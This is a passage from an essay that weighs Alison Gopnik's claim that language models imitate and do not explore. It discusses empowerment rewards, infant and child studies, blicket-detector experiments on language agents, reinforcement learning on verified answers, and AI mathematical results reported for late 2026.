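Gopnik's other objection is more useful to engineers because it identifies an ability that language models lack. She says they do not run experiments and then revise what they have learned about the world. She considers reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, too narrow to provide this ability, since a mouse that cares only about cheese will learn little about the rest of the maze. One remedy is to reward the program for finding new information, but it may then watch television static indefinitely, because random noise is always new.

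She favours a reward called empowerment, which Daniel Polani and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes:

Empowerment = max I(A; O), where I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome before it acts, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could divide its choices among the available actions. For a switch that reliably controls a lamp, the maximum occurs when the agent chooses on and off equally often. The outcome then has 1 bit of uncertainty before the agent acts and none afterwards, so the result is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the switch isn't connected to the lamp, flipping it removes no uncertainty, and the result is 0.

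| Device | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Switch that reliably controls a lamp | 1 |
| Switch that gives the wrong result one time in ten | 0.53 |
| Dimmer with eight reliable levels | 3 |
| Dial that picks one of eight levels at random | 0 |
| Switch with no connection to the lamp | 0 |

A program designed to seek novelty would keep using the random dial, even though the dial gives no more control than the dead switch. High empowerment requires actions whose effects are both varied and reliable.

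In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, a 2024 conference paper, Gopnik connects this measure to her work on causes. Many philosophers now hold that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. An experimenter who varies X and watches Y is therefore looking for mutual information between actions and outcomes. Gopnik concludes that learning an accurate causal model will necessarily increase an agent's empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment will acquire a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one.

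"Necessarily" is too strong. The moon causes the tides, and Gopnik says that in such cases the intervention can be theoretical, because the tides would change if somebody could move the moon. But an imaginary intervention doesn't increase what an agent can control. The idea also lacks a full mathematical theory. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), Yiu, Allen and colleagues, with Gopnik as last author, point out that the standard mathematics of causal models does not explain why a learner chooses one experiment over another. Reinforcement learning explains actions, but typically has no way to build a causal model from them.

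The best evidence that people seek this kind of control comes from infants. In the 1970s Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking moved it. Three-month-olds learned to kick, and kept kicking when they had almost stopped looking at the mobile, apart from a glance to check that it still worked. In a 2023 study with the same set-up, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still. Keeping still makes sense if they were testing whether their kicks moved the mobile, since a baby who only wanted to see it move would have kicked all the time.

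Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Participants watched a narrator put stars into three on-screen machines, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine always produced a star of the same size. On another, the slot's size determined the star's size. The third produced sizes at random. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked participants for new things, including an extra-small star and a dim light bulb. Finally, they asked which machine participants would keep for work, to make new things, and which for play.

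| Response | Chance (%) | Children (%) | Adults (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the extra-small star with the right slot | 33 | 46 | 81 |
| Made the dim bulb with a right slot | 17 | 48 | 69 |
| Kept the machine with variety and control, for work | 33 | 49 | 75 |
| Kept the machine with variety and control, for play | 33 | 31 | 59 |

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. The choice of slot controlled size on one machine and brightness on the other, while the feature it did not control varied at random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46 per cent of the children and 63 per cent of the adults chose the correct slot out of eight. More than 70 per cent of the children also picked the right machine for making things bigger or brighter, so most of them could ignore variation they could not control.

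Yiu and colleagues conclude that even children use empowerment as a guide. The results clearly show that children can recognize a controllable machine and use it to make what someone has asked for. But anyone with a definite goal should choose the machine that can reach it, whether or not control is rewarding in itself. The play question is a better test of whether control is rewarding in itself, and there the children spread their choices almost evenly over the three machines. Gopnik had said on Mindscape earlier in 2025 that children seem to like playing with a machine that is surprising in a systematic way. In this study, only the adults showed that preference. The researchers did not test any AI system, so the study also provides no evidence that language models would do worse.

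If the models lack empowerment, engineers can try to supply it. Gopnik works with AI researchers at Berkeley who are trying to build active learning and causal models into machines. This fits with the concession in *Science* that an artificial truth-seeker is possible. Work that she encourages could therefore make her account of what is missing out of date.

### What to regulate

In early 2026 Gopnik told the golem and stone soup stories to film-makers and writers in Los Angeles, at an event that the John Templeton Foundation supported and reported on. She said that AI needs regulation through the ordinary legislative process, and pointed out that even someone opening a hot-dog stand has to follow many regulations. The foundation's account lists three further aims: a share of the profits for creators whose work trains the systems, legal rules like those on libel and liability to settle who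 is responsible for misinformation, and action on the concentration of power in the few companies that control advanced AI.

The comparison with earlier technologies supports this programme. Farrell and colleagues note that markets, like print, eventually got safeguards, such as deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. People inside and outside the industries had to work for them. The article also explains why pay and ownership belong together. Producers of information, such as writers, and distributors, such as publishers, need each other, but each side profits from paying the other less. When a handful of companies own the models, they can more easily keep the gains, which is close to Orchard's complaint about the soup. Someone who expects AGI within five years could support all of these measures.

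Several people who heard the talk worried that Gopnik was underestimating the risks of rapidly advancing AI that influences life-and-death decisions. That week's news included the US military's use of AI to help plan attacks and power autonomous weapons. Gopnik replied that she did not mean to play down the stakes, since cultural technologies have often destabilized societies. She said the golem story "is actually a distraction from the real worries".

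Her reply answers people who worry only about a machine turning on its makers, but it doesn't fully address these listeners' worry. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person without having a mind or wanting anything. It also differs from print or a library, because a book does harm only through what its readers do. Libel law is a good model for a chatbot that spreads a false accusation, but the rules for hot-dog stands are a better precedent for software that selects targets, because they apply before anyone gets hurt.

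## Tests on reasoning models and agents, 2025 and 2026

The models that Gopnik and her colleagues tested up to 2023 had learned mainly by predicting text. In a Conversations with Tyler interview on 30 October 2025, Tyler Cowen objected that her article in *Science* had not considered reasoning models, which companies train further to work through a problem in steps before answering. He said these models could already prove some theorems, and that AI was making small scientific discoveries almost every day. Gopnik answered that reasoning models work the same way as earlier models. She said the web contains patterns of reasoning as well as facts, such as the steps people took to solve a maths problem, and a model can find the general pattern and reproduce it elsewhere. Cowen said that when he invented an economics problem nobody had seen, the model usually beat human economists. Gopnik asked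 whether it would ever produce a new insight about economics or would only use the existing apparatus.

Her reply is weaker than it seems, because economists and mathematicians also learn patterns of reasoning from books and teachers, and familiar steps can lead to a new result. But Gopnik also said what would impress her, which makes the dispute easier to settle. In October 2025 she described a model that designed experiments and so told people something new about the world. In early 2026, at the event that the John Templeton Foundation reported on, she named a system that could explore "the actual external world" by itself and change what it thought as a result. She still held her view that July, when *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) added a story about a digital child to those of the golem and the stone soup.

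### Agents that choose their own tests

The language models in the 2023 paper only read about tests of a blicket detector. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let models choose the tests in a text game. Each move put one object on the detector or took one off. After at most 32 moves, the model had to say which objects were blickets. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets. With eight objects and two possible rules, there were 512 hypotheses. A simple program that always made the most informative move solved every version.

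The language models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse when the machine needed both blickets (the conjunctive rule) than when either one was enough (the disjunctive rule). To test reasoning separately from exploration, GX-Chen and colleagues also gave every model the same records of tests, including ideal records from the simple program. With ideal evidence, all the models improved on conjunctive machines, but only R1 came close to a perfect score. When R1 had to gather its own evidence, however, it sometimes explored less efficiently than a program making random moves. This fits Gopnik's emphasis on gathering evidence, since R1 could reason well from good tests but was poor at choosing them.

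The models also shared a bias with human adults. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, the models saw evidence that a machine was conjunctive, then ambiguous evidence about new objects on the same machine. Four-year-olds in the original study applied the conjunctive rule to the new objects, while adults and most of the models leaned towards the disjunctive one. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this bias from text written mostly by adults, though they did not trace it to the training data. If they are right, the models received adults' assumptions along with their knowledge, which is a good example of transmission.

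The researchers removed the bias fairly easily by having the model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. The procedure gave the model no information about the particular machine, so the model must already have been able to represent the unusual conjunctive rule but had not given it enough weight.

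By April 2026 the standard problem had become too easy for at least one model. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, researchers at the company Amigo AI report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right rule and the right blickets every time, although the prompt named both possible rules. They therefore made the machine change without warning. It first needed two particular objects, then, after several successes, the other three together.

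Without help, the model identified the new rule and objects in 22 of the 30 runs in which it saw evidence of the change. In the other eight it answered that all five objects were blickets, so it had given up the old rule but failed to narrow down the new one. A written plan for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the evidence and verifying the answer raised the score to 31 out of 33. Adding a second model to watch for signs of a rule change raised it to 41 out of 43. The second model helped mainly by preventing early answers. The agent with the plan stopped before seeing any evidence of the change in 28 per cent of all runs without the second model and 6 per cent with it.

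The paper says that current AI agents can't revise the set of hypotheses they are considering. Its own results for the unaided model suggest otherwise, at least for this kind of change. The model did much worse when the order of placing the objects mattered, scoring 20 per cent unaided and 30 per cent with the plan and the monitor in the main comparison. Many children in the 2022 museum study tried different orders without prompting, but nobody has compared children with models on this harder version.

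In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), including Gopnik, renamed the blickets "nexioms" and let 102 adults and six language models test four objects freely. The table gives the share of trials in which they got both the objects and the rule right.

| Participant | Conjunctive machine | Disjunctive machine |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
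| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both machines. It also used slightly fewer tests in its successful conjunctive trials (about 10.4, compared with the adults' 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remained below the "top" humans, but they defined top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5's lead over the average adult is less certain than it looks, because its 24 trials repeated six arrangements four times each. The study included no children, so it doesn't show whether four-year-olds would still beat the best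 models.

The human results give Gopnik's view better support. Another 102 adults watched the tests that the first group had chosen. On conjunctive machines they identified the right objects 45 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the people who had chosen the tests, although both groups saw the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of somebody else's tests, and scored 12 per cent. That figure is harder to interpret, because a result from a different test can mislead.

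### Visual tests designed for children

Gopnik also counts perception as part of truth-seeking, and the models have done worse at it. In *KiVA* (2024), Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, including Gopnik, showed participants an everyday object before and after it changed in colour, size or number, or was rotated or reflected. Participants had to say what had changed and how, then choose the picture that showed the same change in a new object. The human participants were 42 children aged three to five and 250 adults. GPT-o1, the strongest of the four models tested, did worse than the children on number and reflection.

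*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports how newer models did on 700 of the KiVA problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right final picture 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-4o and 39 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Guessing would give about 33 per cent. Sonnet named the type of change correctly 99 per cent of the time and also solved every standard blicket machine, so its difficulty was more likely with the pictures than with finding rules in general. The KiVA problems are public, so any of these models might have seen them in training.

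In the largest comparison with children, *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) gave models six tasks that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had taken in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The strongest models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Gopnik had told Cowen that reasoning models were often bad at basic arithmetic, but GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every maths item correctly in one analysis. Every model was close to chance on mental rotation, where the task is to tell which of two shapes is a turned version of a third and which is its mirror image. Neural networks in general do not seem to have this limit, since Tan and colleagues cite specialized vision networks that do the task very well.

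Neither visual test allows exploration, so neither measures how well a model investigates an unfamiliar object. All these results also date quickly. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini solved 25 per cent of the conjunctive nexiom problems, and its successor GPT-5-mini solved 63 per cent. None of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. According to *PainterBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September.

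### Training on correct answers

Gopnik told Cowen that reasoning models still make things up because they are trained to produce what people will like, not what is true. That fairly describes training on human ratings, but reasoning models are also trained on checked answers, which rewards them for being right. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who write about a question get it wrong. A model trained to predict their text does best by giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own solutions and a program marks them. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward equals the probability of being right, so the model does best by always giving the right answer, whatever most people wrote.

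This reward works only where something can check the answer, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The model must also succeed sometimes before it can learn. In a common version of the method, the model attempts a problem eight times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the average. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones count +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

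Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second view in their 2025 paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when each had many attempts. Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for longer and on more varied problems, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt.

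The distinction matters less than it seems for long problems. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step argument about once in a million attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. Even if training only made each step more reliable, it could let a model produce results that the original would almost never have produced.

### New results in mathematics and computing

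By late 2026, AI had produced results of a kind that no earlier test of Gopnik's view had measured. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof is partly a human achievement.

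A result from the previous month is a clearer case of a model working alone. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether a list of true-or-false conditions, each involving three variables, can all hold at once. Much of computer science had assumed that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a method that is faster than this assumption allows. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" how OpenAI's AI refuted the same assumption that month with a computer-checked proof. If these systems only passed on what people had written, they would have repeated the assumption.

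The best evidence on how well models choose experiments comes from "TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts.

### Do these results refute the view?

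The 2023 paper defined imitation as copying or generalizing within what people already know. By that definition, the claim that language models only imitate is now false. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy, and the 3-SAT method contradicted what most experts believed. If "what people already know" included everything that follows logically from it, every human proof would be imitation too. The paper's narrow definition of innovation, as knowledge that comes from contact with a changing world, would also exclude human proofs, because a mathematician with a pencil has no more of that contact than Claude does.

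A better defence of Gopnik's view is based on how these systems learned. The 2023 paper made a partial exception for reinforcement learning systems that learn by acting on their surroundings. Training in which a program marks a model's answers is not quite the same, but a model that submits a proof, has it rejected and tries again also gets information that no writer supplied. The new results could then show what this further training adds, without contradicting the claim about models trained only on text. This defence is reasonable, but it would mean that the claim no longer describes the leading AI systems that people use. Gopnik also gave Cowen a different defence, that reasoning models work like all the others.

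The model's result on TasteVal comes close to passing Gopnik's test of designing informative experiments. The model had to find out by experiment how a neural network behaves in training, which is a fact about the world. But the score measures efficiency, so it is better evidence that the model chose its experiments well than that it discovered something nobody knew.

Her other test requires exploring the external world, and neither proof checking nor running experiments on a computer meets it. A model doesn't necessarily need a body to learn about physical things. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a 2024 project in which AI agents designed antibody fragments that were then tested in laboratory experiments. But a system whose proposals are tested in a laboratory is not yet one that explores by itself.

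In October 2025 Gopnik saw a "giant gap" between language models and robotics. A month later the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had improved with practice at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, and had more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. People had chosen the tasks and corrected the robots when they made mistakes. Gopnik's example of exploration is a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado and turns it over, and many of his experiments don't get any of it into his mouth.
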